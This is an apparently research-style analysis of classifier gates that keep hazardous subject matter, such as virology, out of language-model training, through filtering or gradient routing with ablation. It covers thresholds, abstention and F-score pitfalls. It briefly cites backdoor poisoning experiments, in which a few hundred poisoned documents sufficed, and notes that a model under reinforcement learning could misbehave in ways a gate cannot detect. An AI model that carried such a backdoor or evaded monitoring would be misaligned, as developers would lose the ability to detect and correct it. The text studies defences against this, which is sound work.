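An experiment by Cloud and colleagues illustrates the first step. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed training on the single word "California" to one coordinate of the model's internal representation. After training, the words most strongly associated with that coordinate included Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. The second step requires the removable parameters to be switched on when unflagged examples arrive, which would explain why DEMix showed no absorption.

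They also suggest that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it. If so, the same kind of feedback that harms a self-labelling model would help the developer, because the more the removable parameters have learned about a subject, the more they would absorb from the next document on it that the classifier misses. Shilov and colleagues found a gradient pattern consistent with this.

### An illustration with two parameters

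The earlier two-parameter model, in which K and R start at 0 and should add up to 1, can illustrate how much a constant rate of misses changes K, though it does not describe a real network. The gate has recall q, so a fraction q of target examples update only R, and the remaining 1 − q update both.

When the prediction error is e = 1 − K − R, an average target example raises K by η(1 − q)e and R by ηe. K therefore stays at 1 − q times R throughout training. Learning stops when K + R reaches 1, which gives:

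K = (1 − q) ÷ (2 − q)

R = 1 ÷ (2 − q)

Ablation removes R and leaves K, which is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.17, at a recall of 0.8. Under filtering, the flagged examples have no effect and there is no R, so the missed examples raise K until it reaches 1. The next table shows how the two methods diverge at a recall of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Target examples so far | Of which missed | K under filtering | K under routing |
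|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Early misses do the same damage under both methods, because R has not yet learned anything. After that, each miss does less damage under routing, because flagged examples keep improving R, which shrinks the error. Under filtering, a miss does less damage only because earlier misses have already done some. The benefit of absorption therefore depends on the removable parameters learning the subject early. If the developer could show the model enough flagged examples before any missed ones, K would stay near 0.

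However, absorption affects ordinary knowledge as well as target knowledge. If an ordinary fact has its own K and R and the gate never flags it, every example updates both parameters equally. Each ends at 0.5, so ablation deletes half of that knowledge. A false positive rate of 2% lowers K only from 0.500 to 0.495. In this model, splitting ordinary knowledge between K and R does far more harm than random false positives do.

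Something similar happened when Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of virology from their largest language model, which had 0.7 billion parameters. Ablation raised its loss by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on the hazardous biology text. They repaired most of the general damage with 32 steps of further training on web text. They then trained the model briefly on two hazardous documents, after which the remaining increases were 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on hazardous text. So the deployed model had kept most of what it needed for general text but had come to depend on the removable parameters to use it.

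Anchor updates prevent that dependence by switching R off, so the prediction is K alone and the error is 1 − K. If some of the ordinary examples are anchors, training can settle only where K = 1 and K + R = 1, so K holds all of the ordinary fact and R holds none. Even a small share of anchors eventually produces this result.

The same argument applies to target data among the anchors. Suppose 80% of target examples are flagged, 19% are unflagged and update both parameters, and 1% are anchors. K is about 0.23 after 1,000 target examples and 0.64 after 10,000, and it keeps rising towards 1. So contaminated anchors undo the protection completely if training lasts long enough. Real training may end well before then, which could be one reason Ward and colleagues' model withstood its few, heavily contaminated anchor updates.

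The model makes several simplifications that could change these numbers. Each fact has its own pair of parameters, so target and ordinary knowledge never share features, and all misses are random. K and R also learn equally fast. If R instead learns at s times the speed of K, then K = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − q + s). At a recall of 0.8 and s = 0.1, K is 0.67 instead of 0.17. The removable part of a real model is usually small, which may make R learn more slowly, but Shilov and colleagues' method beat filtering even with a small removable part.

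In a real network, unlike the two-parameter model, a hidden unit can contribute the product of an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight v, so the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. A unit that is already in use therefore learns faster than an idle one, and a small removable part can learn faster as it specialises. This could plausibly make absorption self-reinforcing, but it would do the same for gating errors. If a gate repeatedly flags one ordinary subject early in training, the removable parameters will specialise in that subject too, and later examples of it that the gate classifies correctly will strengthen the features that ablation deletes.

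## How do unequal costs set the threshold, and when should the gate abstain?

Setting a gate's threshold means choosing which error to make more often. Once a developer can put a cost on each error, a short calculation gives the best threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this calculation for classifiers in general.

Suppose a document has probability p of being target data. A false positive costs C_FP, a false negative costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the document costs (1 − p) · C_FP on average, because flagging is a mistake only if the document is ordinary. Leaving it unflagged costs p · C_FN on average. Flagging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN, which rearranges to:

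p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

With equal costs, the threshold is one half. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/101, or about 1%, and the gate should flag many documents that are almost certainly ordinary. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a developer can measure both in units of one lost ordinary document.

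The costs need a fixed baseline, though. Dropping a document leaves the model as it was, whatever the document contained. A developer could therefore record zero for every dropped document, a cost of 100 for every miss, and a benefit of 1 for every ordinary document that gets through. The threshold is still 1/101, but the totals now depend on how many ordinary documents there are. That is harmless when comparing two gates on one corpus, but it can mislead in reinforcement learning, where the share of target data changes during training. Elkan criticises the cost table of a published loan dataset for a similar reason. The table assigns a cost to turning away a good customer but not to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases.

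Costs can also differ between documents. The bank loses the whole payment when it approves a fraud, so its threshold should fall as the payment grows. If a false alarm costs 1, missing a detailed laboratory protocol costs 1,000, and missing a news story about the same pathogen costs 5, the thresholds are about 0.1% and 17%, so a single threshold will be wrong for at least one of them.

Someone has to supply those numbers. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed a separate cost for a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions. It had language models compare four questions at a time and pick the ones where failure would matter most and least, then fitted a statistical model to these choices to estimate each question's cost. A developer could rank target documents this way, but the ranking would reflect opinions about the subject matter, not how much a model learns from each document.

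### Probabilities that match the corpus

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that one in a hundred documents scored at 1% is target data. Small errors in p matter at such a low threshold. If only one in a thousand of those documents is target data, the gate loses 999 ordinary documents to avoid one miss that is as bad as losing 100.

A common source of miscalibration is a classifier trained on a different mix of documents from the corpus. Elkan gives a formula for correcting this, which is simplest in terms of odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

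corpus odds = classifier odds × (corpus base-rate odds ÷ training-set base-rate odds)

If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of target and ordinary documents and then applied to the invented corpus, where the base rate is 1%, the correction divides the odds by 99. A score of 0.5 then means a 1% probability that a document is a target. The cost-based threshold of 1/101 corresponds to a score of about 0.497, and a probability threshold of one half corresponds to a score of 0.99. A developer who trains on balanced data and flags everything above 0.5 has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The correction assumes that each class contains the same kind of documents in the training data and the corpus.

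Some classifiers rank documents well but estimate probabilities poorly. Elkan notes this about naive Bayes, whose scores tend to be too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the threshold by experiment. For an update gate, that means labelling a random sample of the corpus and choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost on that sample.

Calibration puts the threshold in the right place, but it can't make the classifier better at telling documents apart. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that most recalibration methods change the scores without changing their order. On a 100-class image dataset, a standard recalibration method made the probabilities more accurate but left the ranking of reliable and unreliable predictions largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking most.

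### Costs that change as the model learns

The rule also assumes that costs add up, so that total harm is the number of misses times C_FN plus the number of false alarms times C_FP. This is roughly true for a bank, where one fraud doesn't reduce the loss from the next, but it is false for a model in training, because the model can learn the same thing from several documents.

In the two-parameter model under filtering, with a learning rate of 0.01, the first missed document raises K by 0.01 and the 200th raises it by about 0.0014. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on English and Spanish stories. The filtered model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once a few Spanish stories got past the filter. The harm can also start slowly. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough,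 so the harm from one more miss was low at first, then high, then low again.

False alarms probably follow the opposite pattern, with each one doing more harm as fewer good examples of a topic remain. Losing one of a thousand articles on cell division hardly matters, but losing the last clear explanation of it does.

The rule survives if the fixed costs give way to marginal ones. Let H be the total harm from m misses and f false alarms. Write h_m for the extra harm from one more miss and h_f for the extra harm from one more false alarm, both at the error counts the gate will actually produce. The gate should flag a document when:

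p > h_f ÷ (h_f + h_m)

This version is circular because the threshold determines the number of errors, which determines the marginal costs, which in turn determine the threshold. A developer can start from a guess and adjust, but may settle on the wrong threshold. If a gate misses so much that the model learns the subject anyway, one more miss adds almost no harm, so the formula gives a threshold that flags even less. A strict gate on the same corpus may also satisfy the formula, because each of its few misses does a lot of harm. So the developer also has to compare total harm at quite different thresholds.

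Under routing, the cost of a miss also depends on the gate's earlier flags, because every correct flag trains the removable parameters and makes later misses less harmful. If a developer concludes that absorption makes misses harmless and sets C_FN to zero, the fixed-cost formula gives a threshold of 1. The gate then flags nothing, so the removable parameters never specialise and absorption stops. The marginal cost of a miss under routing therefore has to include the training that the removable parameters lose.

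A developer who can't assign a cost to each error may find it easier to set a limit, such as losing at most 2% of ordinary documents. Lei and colleagues prove, for models that can refuse questions, that a cap on unnecessary refusals acts like a fixed cost for each one, equal to the benefit of allowing one more. A gate's limit likewise implies a cost ratio. If the documents right at the threshold have a 5% chance of being target data, the developer is treating a miss as 19 times as costly as a false alarm.

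### The cost of settings A and B

The invented corpus shows how much the action taken on a flagged document can matter. Setting A misses 1,000 target documents and setting B misses 4,000, but setting A raises many more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that losing an ordinary document costs 1 and fully learning a target document costs 100. Each miss then costs 100 under filtering, but only 1 under routing if absorption lets through just 1% of the effect.

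| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, at 1 each | 19,800 | 990 |
| Misses under filtering, at 100 each | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| **Total under filtering** | **119,800** | **400,990** |
| Misses under routing, at 1 each | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| **Total under routing** | **20,800** | **4,990** |

With the same classifier and corpus, the high-recall setting costs less than a third as much as the high-precision setting under filtering. Under routing, the high-precision setting costs about a quarter as much as the high-recall one.

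The threshold rule explains the reversal. The two settings give different results for 21,810 documents, of which 3,000, or about 14%, are target data. When filtering, the gate should flag anything above 1%, so it should flag this group. When routing with a 1% leak, it should flag only what is above 50%, so it should leave this group alone. The break-even point is 18,810 ÷ 3,000, or about 6.3, so setting A is better whenever a miss does more harm than losing 6.3 documents.

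The reversal therefore happens only if the cost of a miss falls from above 6.3 to below it. If a fully learned document costs 100, absorption has to let through less than 6.3% of the effect. A developer who fears a pandemic might set that cost at 1,000 instead. Even with a 1% leak, a miss would then cost 10, and setting A would be the better choice under routing as well.

The 1% figure also has to hold for both settings, which is doubtful because setting B gives the removable parameters less to learn from. In the two-parameter model, K ends at 0.09 with setting A's recall and at 0.29 with setting B's. If complete knowledge of the subject costs 1,000,000, as much as 10,000 fully learned documents, setting A costs about 111,000 and setting B about 287,000. Setting A, which has higher recall, is therefore better even with absorption. Setting B, which has higher precision, is better under routing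 only if leakage stays very low when the gate misses 40% of the target data, and only training runs can show whether it does.

The table assigns a false alarm the same cost under both methods, although a false alarm can do more harm under routing. It therefore probably understates the contrast between the methods, because a lower false-alarm cost would favour setting A under filtering and a higher one would favour setting B under routing.

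The assumption that costs are additive matters most. Suppose the first miss still costs 100, but the harm levels off at 50,000 as the model masters the subject, following 50,000 × (1 − e^(−m/500)) for m misses. Under filtering, setting A now costs about 63,000 and setting B about 51,000, so the more precise setting, B, is better. Flagging nothing would cost 50,000, less than either. If a few hundred documents are enough to teach a subject, a filter that misses 1,000 has removed ordinary data for little benefit. A better classifier that missed only 100, with the same number of false alarms, would cost about 29,000. Under filtering, higher recall is worth more false alarms only if it is high enough to keep the model from learning the subject.

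### A gate that may decline to decide

A classifier does not have to give a verdict on every document. Suppose that abstaining costs d whether the document is target or ordinary. The gate now has three options with these expected costs:

- Flag: (1 − p) · C_FP
- Leave unflagged: p · C_FN
- Abstain: d

Abstaining beats leaving the document unflagged when p is above d ÷ C_FN. It beats flagging when p is below 1 − d ÷ C_FP. The gate should therefore abstain when:

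d ÷ C_FN < p < 1 − d ÷ C_FP

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for rejecting uncertain cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a form of the rule in which both errors cost 1, abstaining costs d, and the classifier abstains when the probability of a positive is between d and 1 − d. Unequal error costs make this range asymmetric. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 100 and abstaining costs 0.5, the gate should abstain when that probability is between 0.5% and 50%. If abstaining costs only 0.1, the range widens to between 0.1% and 90%. The range closes, and the gate should always decide, once d reaches C_FP · C_FN ÷ (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. In this example, that limit is about 0.99.

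Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. With equal error costs, a case at the edge of the band has probability d of being misclassified. As d rises, the band narrows, and the expected fraction of errors among the cases leaving it at each point is d. If the probabilities are accurate, a developer can estimate the errors from unlabelled documents by counting how many the gate rejects at each value of d.

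Accurate probabilities are hard to obtain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that needs neither probabilities nor costs. The method limits the share of each class that the classifier may reject and searches for two thresholds within those limits. With an update gate, a developer could set separate caps on the shares of target and ordinary documents left undecided.

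### Abstaining still trains the model

A constant abstention cost d suits an output gate, which can pass a difficult case to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that alerts its driver when it can't interpret the road. The driver's attention costs about the same whatever the camera saw, and the driver then makes the decision.

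When an update gate abstains, the training code still has to do something with the document. If the default is ordinary training, abstaining under filtering is the same as not flagging, so it is not a third option. Either way, the cost is 100 for a target document and zero for an ordinary one.

Abstention becomes a real option when uncertain documents get their own treatment, as they do in SGTM. Its cost then depends on what the document turns out to be. Write d_T for the cost of putting a target document in the uncertain set and d_O for an ordinary one. Take C_FN as the cost of treating a target document as confidently ordinary. In terms of the odds p ÷ (1 − p), abstaining is best between two limits:

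d_O ÷ (C_FN − d_T) < odds < (C_FP − d_O) ÷ d_T

If, again using invented numbers, C_FN is 100, C_FP is 1, absorption reduces d_T to 1, and d_O is 0.05, the gate should abstain when p is between about 0.05% and 49%. The average document in the invented corpus has a 1% chance of being target data, which is well inside that range. To count as confidently ordinary, a document would have to be about one-twentieth as likely as average to be target data.

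These costs also depend on the sizes of the sets. If the confident ordinary set became empty, no step would train the model in its deployed form, and the cost of sending one more ordinary document to the uncertain set would rise sharply. The classifier's scores contain no information about d_T and d_O, so a developer has to measure them by training several models that differ only in how they treat the same uncertain documents, then comparing the models after ablation.

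Alternatively, a developer can send the uncertain cases to a person or a stronger classifier before training starts. A reviewer's time costs about the same for every document, so Chow's original assumption holds again. A developer preparing a fixed corpus can wait for these decisions, but in reinforcement learning the wait would delay every training step.

### Coverage and selective risk

Research on selective classification measures abstention with two quantities. Coverage is the share of examples on which the classifier gives a verdict. Selective risk is the average loss on those examples, usually the error rate. Lowering the required confidence raises coverage and normally raises risk too. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) traces to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work. According to *Refined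 Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied an extreme version of the problem in which the classifier may give a verdict only when it is certain to be right.

A developer can fix the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach. Their algorithm sorts a labelled sample by the network's confidence and searches for a threshold. At each candidate, it counts the mistakes above the threshold and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. On CIFAR-10, their network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered every time. With a 2% error limit, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, it answered 85% of the time and got 1.5% of those answers wrong. With a 1% limit, it answered 79% of the time.

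An update gate can do great damage even when it scores very well on these measures. Suppose the gate flags documents above setting B's threshold, leaves those below setting A's threshold unflagged, and abstains on the 21,810 in between. Its coverage is 97.8%. Among the documents it decides, it makes 990 false alarms and 1,000 misses, for a selective risk of 0.2%, compared with error rates of 2.1% for setting A and 0.5% for setting B.

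The total cost depends on what happens to the undecided documents. Under filtering, training on them as ordinary text brings the total to 400,990, as in setting B. Dropping them brings it to 119,800, as in setting A. If a reviewer who never errs can sort them for 0.2 each, the total is about 105,000. The selective risk is 0.2% in every case. Like accuracy, it weights a miss and a false alarm equally, so a gate that flagged nothing would meet a 1% risk limit.

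### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the average selective risk a user would see if coverage were chosen uniformly at random. A gate's developer instead uses one threshold, usually at high coverage, for a whole training run.

An average over thresholds can therefore favour the wrong classifier. In one experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a method had a favourable area under the curve and did best at coverages of 50% to 70%, but it missed more of the critical cases at 80%.

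In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise AURC on different grounds. AURC is the area under a curve that plots the error rate among accepted cases at each coverage. A mistake near the top of the ranking counts heavily because few other cases dilute it at low coverage. In a ranking of 1,000 cases, a mistake in first place adds about eleven times as much to the area as one in the middle. Traub and colleagues also show that improving a classifier can make its AURC worse.

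One proposed measure divides the accepted mistakes by the number of all cases, accepted or not, and takes the area under the resulting curve. This area is the average risk of an undetected failure, and a mistake ranked first by confidence counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle. In tests of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five. For an update gate, a confident mistake may deserve extra weight, since the worst misses are those that enter the confident ordinary set, but that weight should be based on the mistake's measured effect on the model rather than on how an average is calculated.

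AURC also ignores how serious each mistake is. Lei and colleagues prove that two systems with right and wrong answers in the same places have the same AURC, even if one makes trivial mistakes and the other makes disastrous ones. AURC can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose two systems each rank ten questions and get one wrong. The first system's mistake is a trivial one in first place, and the second's is a serious one in fifth. The second system gets the better AURC because its mistake comes later, but on Lei and colleagues' cost-weighted measure, the first system is better once the serious mistake costs about two and a half times as much as the trivial one.

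A more accurate model can do worse when errors are weighted by cost. In UtilityBench, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini scored 0.82 on the cost-weighted measure, which runs from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73. Gemini answered less often, avoided more of the high-cost mistakes and refused more of the questions that had no proper answer. A gate tuned for accuracy could likewise make high-cost mistakes by deciding when it should abstain. The theory for improving abstention does not yet address unequal costs, since Rabanser and Papernot's analysis of what separates a selective classifier from an ideal one covers only errors of equal cost.

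### Uneven abstention

An overall curve can hide a group of examples on which the classifier does badly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention usually raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Abstention worked well on models that were equally accurate on every group before abstaining.

Abstention tends to hurt rare groups most. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. Those papers are about people, but in a training corpus the groups are subjects and writing styles. A gate might abstain on most documents about a minor branch of virology and decide nearly everything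 about influenza. If the default is to train on undecided documents, the deployed model learns the minor branch.

Changing the confidence score may narrow the gaps in coverage between groups, but not reliably. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images with descriptions, using a threshold meant to let them answer about 80% of the time. One dataset shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. When confidence was the gap between the scores of the two best-matching classes, the models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average on the group they answered least. That score partly measured whether the bird matched its background. Using the raw score of the best class reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

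On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one of the three models, it also failed to make coverage more equal. Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with the original score plus random noise. Enough noise always evens out coverage, because it weakens the link between confidence and everything else, including correctness. For that same model, some amount of noise made coverage at least as equal as the new score did, with an error rate at least as low. A developer who adjusts a gate to treat subjects more evenly should make the same comparison.

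### When the data change

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds only if the labelled sample comes from the same distribution as the data the classifier will be used on. A developer filtering a fixed corpus can ensure this by labelling a random sample of that corpus. A sample from last year's corpus or a public collection of hazardous texts may have a different distribution, so the guarantee may not hold.

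When the data do shift, confidence becomes less informative. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted photographs, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital it had not seen in training. As the data moved further from the training data, the classifiers fell further below ideal selection and made more of their mistakes with high confidence. An update gate would not put such a confident mistake on target data in the uncertain set.

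In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often abstention fails in language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They set thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%, then tested the models on new subjects, new label frequencies and altered lists of options. With a threshold on the highest probability, the error rate broke the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model. With a threshold on a score trained to predict errors from several signals, it broke the limit in 3 to 5. The statistical guarantees for both thresholds cover data like the calibration set but not unforeseen shifts.

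When only the frequency of the classes changed, a simple statistical test on the model's predicted labels caught 95% to 99% of cases, while monitors based on confidence or on the model's internal representations missed the shift. The equivalent for a gate is to track the share of examples it flags. In reinforcement learning, a fall in that share is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped misbehaving or may be misbehaving in ways the gate can't detect.

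*Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews work showing that, without further assumptions, no classifier can be reliable on every input under arbitrary shift, but that guarantees become possible if the classifier may abstain. These guarantees depend on abstention being safe. When an update gate is undecided about an example, the only default that leaves the weights unchanged is to drop it, which discards ordinary data along with the target data.

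## Is a precision-weighted F-score the right measure?

A developer comparing many classifiers and thresholds usually wants one number to rank them by. When target data are rare, that number is often an F-score, which combines precision and recall and can give more weight to either. The precision-weighted version, F0.5, can be a poor choice even when false positives do the most damage, because with a weak classifier, the threshold that maximises F0.5 flags examples that are probably ordinary.

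The general formula uses three of the four counts from the invented corpus:

Fβ = (1 + β²) · hits ÷ ((1 + β²) · hits + β² · misses + false alarms)

The score equals precision at β = 0 and approaches recall as β grows. F1, the most common version, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the smaller of the two.

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the score to van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook on search engines. Van Rijsbergen wanted a measure for a user who considers recall β times as important as precision, meaning that equal small gains in recall and precision raise the score by the same amount when recall is β times precision. He assumed that users are less willing to give up precision the more recall they already have. The harmonic mean fits that assumption, but Christen and colleagues point out that the geometric mean does too,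 so the choice between them is somewhat arbitrary.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 31% | 86% | 1% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| F0.5 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| F2 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Setting B scores much higher than setting A on F0.5 but slightly lower on F2. The order changes at a β of about 1.9, so the choice of β determines which setting scores higher. In the earlier cost calculation, setting A was better whenever a miss did more harm than losing 6.3 ordinary documents. A developer can try to measure that harm, but β doesn't correspond to it in any simple way.

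### The threshold that maximises an F-score

Hits plus false alarms make up the flagged documents, and hits plus misses make up the target documents, so the formula can also be written as:

Fβ = (1 + β²) · hits ÷ (flagged documents + β² · target documents)

The number of target documents is fixed. Flagging one more document, with probability p of being target data, adds (1 + β²)p to the numerator on average and exactly 1 to the denominator. A fraction rises when the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so flagging the document helps when (1 + β²)p is greater than the current score. If F* is the best score the classifier can reach, the best threshold is therefore:

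p > F* ÷ (1 + β²)

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved this for F1, where the threshold is half the best score. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) showed that maximising Fβ is equivalent to minimising total cost when a false alarm costs F* and a miss costs 1 + β² − F*. Those costs give the same threshold under the previous section's rule, C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

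| Best score reached | Threshold for F0.5 | Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss, F0.5 | Threshold for F2 | Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss, F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.78 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

If the best F0.5 a classifier can reach is 0.45, the threshold that achieves it is 0.36, which treats a false alarm as only 0.56 times as costly as a miss. The gate then flags some documents that are probably ordinary. Tuning on F0.5 treats false alarms as the costlier error only if the best score is above 0.625, and the four-to-one ratio that β = 0.5 seems to imply requires a perfect classifier.

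The F0.5 threshold falls as the classifier gets worse, so the gate flags documents more freely when its flags are least reliable. This works against a developer who chose F0.5 to protect ordinary data. If the error costs are fixed instead, the threshold stays the same as the classifier gets worse, and fewer documents have a high enough probability to reach it.

F2 has the opposite problem for data filtering, because it gives misses too little weight. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 1/101. Since β² = F* ÷ threshold − 1, where F* is the best score, β would have to be about 9.5 when the best score is 0.9. F2 counts a miss as at least 100 false alarms only if the best score is below 0.05. At a best score of 0.65, it counts a miss as about 6.7 false alarms, which is close to the break-even value of 6.3 and explains why settings A and B nearly tie.

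A classifier that has learned nothing may give every document the same probability, the base rate. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging every document then maximises expected F1, however rare the positives are. The threshold formula gives the same result for any β above zero, including 0.5. Under routing, this gate would send the entire corpus to parameters that the developer later deletes.

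They also studied how this could happen in practice, when tagging biomedical articles from a list of 26,853 labels. If a classifier loses the features that predict a rare label, tuning that label's threshold for F1 leads the classifier to apply the label frequently. A modular gate with a separate threshold for each hazardous subject could fail the same way. The subject with the weakest classifier could get the loosest threshold, and its module would fill with ordinary text.

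The best threshold also depends on the other cases in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, it would need a probability above one third. A developer who tuned thresholds to maximize the F-score separately on different parts of a corpus could therefore flag a document in one part but not an identical document in another.

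### Scores that depend on the corpus

Precision depends on the base rate, so every F-score with a finite β does too. Setting A, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, has an F0.5 of 0.96 if half the documents are target data, 0.36 if 1% are, and 0.05 if 0.1% are, even though its error rates within each class stay the same.

The base rate can change which setting scores higher. On a test set with equal numbers of target and ordinary documents, F0.5 is 0.96 for setting A and 0.88 for setting B. On the invented corpus, it is 0.36 for A and 0.79 for B. A developer who used a balanced test set to find the more precise gate would wrongly pick A. In reinforcement learning, the share of target data changes during training, so a falling F-score may only mean that the model misbehaves less often.

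True negatives don't appear in the formula. That made sense for search engines, where the number of irrelevant documents is huge and often unknown. For an update gate, the true negatives are the ordinary documents the deployed model learns from. Setting A's 19,800 false alarms are 2% of the invented corpus's 990,000 ordinary documents. In a specialist corpus with 25,000 ordinary documents, the same number of false alarms would be 79%, yet F0.5 would still be 0.36. The omission matters less when a developer compares gates on a single corpus, because the true negatives then follow from the other counts.

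The F-score weights precision and recall differently from gate to gate, even on a single corpus. Christen and colleagues rewrite it as an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall and show that the weights depend on the classifier's own results, which they compare to measuring with an elastic ruler. For F0.5, recall gets 8% of the weight under setting A and 26% under setting B.

Very different gates can also have the same F-score. Christen and colleagues give an example in which a classifier with 94% precision and 65% recall and another with 65% precision and 93% recall both have an F1 of 0.77. They recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside the F-score, since one of these classifiers might suit routing and the other filtering.

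Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) are harsher on F1. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, they judged 32 measures on two criteria, and F1 was the only one that failed both. The first criterion is whether a measure is proper, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can't have a better expected score than one with correct probabilities. The second is whether it describes either purely statistical performance or the value of decisions with error costs properly included.

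The first failure can mislead a developer who has already set the threshold from the error costs. Suppose those costs mean that a filter should flag every document with a probability above 1%. A classifier with correct probabilities flags many ordinary documents and gets a low F0.5. Another classifier that reports a tenth of each true probability flags only documents whose true probability is above about 10%. It will probably get a higher F0.5, even though it keeps documents that should be dropped at those costs.

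### Fixing recall or precision

A developer can fix either precision or recall and compare gates on the other, instead of combining the two in one score. Two gates with the same recall on the same corpus miss the same number of target documents, so the one with higher precision has fewer false alarms. If documents within each class matter equally, that gate does less total harm, whatever the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm.

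Choosing a recall target is difficult. Van Calster and colleagues consider the reasonable-sounding requirement that a test find at least 90% of cancers. The threshold needed to meet it can vary widely with the classifier and the base rate. The same is true of a gate. Raising recall from 90% to 95% on the invented corpus catches 500 more target documents. If the gate also flags 5,000 more ordinary documents, that is ten for each extra target document, and if it flags 500,000 more, that is a thousand for each. We can't judge from a recall target alone whether the extra target documents are worth the extra false positives.

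A minimum recall is easier to defend under filtering, where harm can depend on the absolute number of misses. If the developer knew that a few hundred missed documents were enough to teach the model something dangerous, as in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, they could calculate the recall needed to stay below that number. The best gate would then be the one that achieved this recall with the fewest false alarms.

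Fixing precision also has a clear interpretation in terms of error costs. At 90% precision, a gate raises one false alarm for every nine hits. If two gates both have 90% precision, the one with higher recall has the lower total error cost as long as the error cost of a miss is more than a ninth that of a false alarm. Recall at 90% precision is therefore a reasonable way to compare routing gates that must flag only high-confidence cases, but the choice of 90% still needs justification.

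Precision, however, describes the data that train the removable parameters and doesn't directly measure how much ordinary knowledge the deployed model loses. Under setting A, 69% of those documents are ordinary, which matters if the developer wants to offer the module to vetted users. The deployed model's loss depends more on the false positive rate, which is only 2%, and on whether the false positives cluster in particular subjects. The deployed model therefore mostly needs a low false positive rate within each ordinary subject, rather than high precision. When target data are rare, precision can be low even if the false positive rate is also low.

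### Areas under curves

Other measures cover all thresholds instead of choosing one. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a random target document gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. The area under the precision-recall curve is called AUPRC. Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave them unchanged, though a gate with a fixed threshold would then flag almost nothing.

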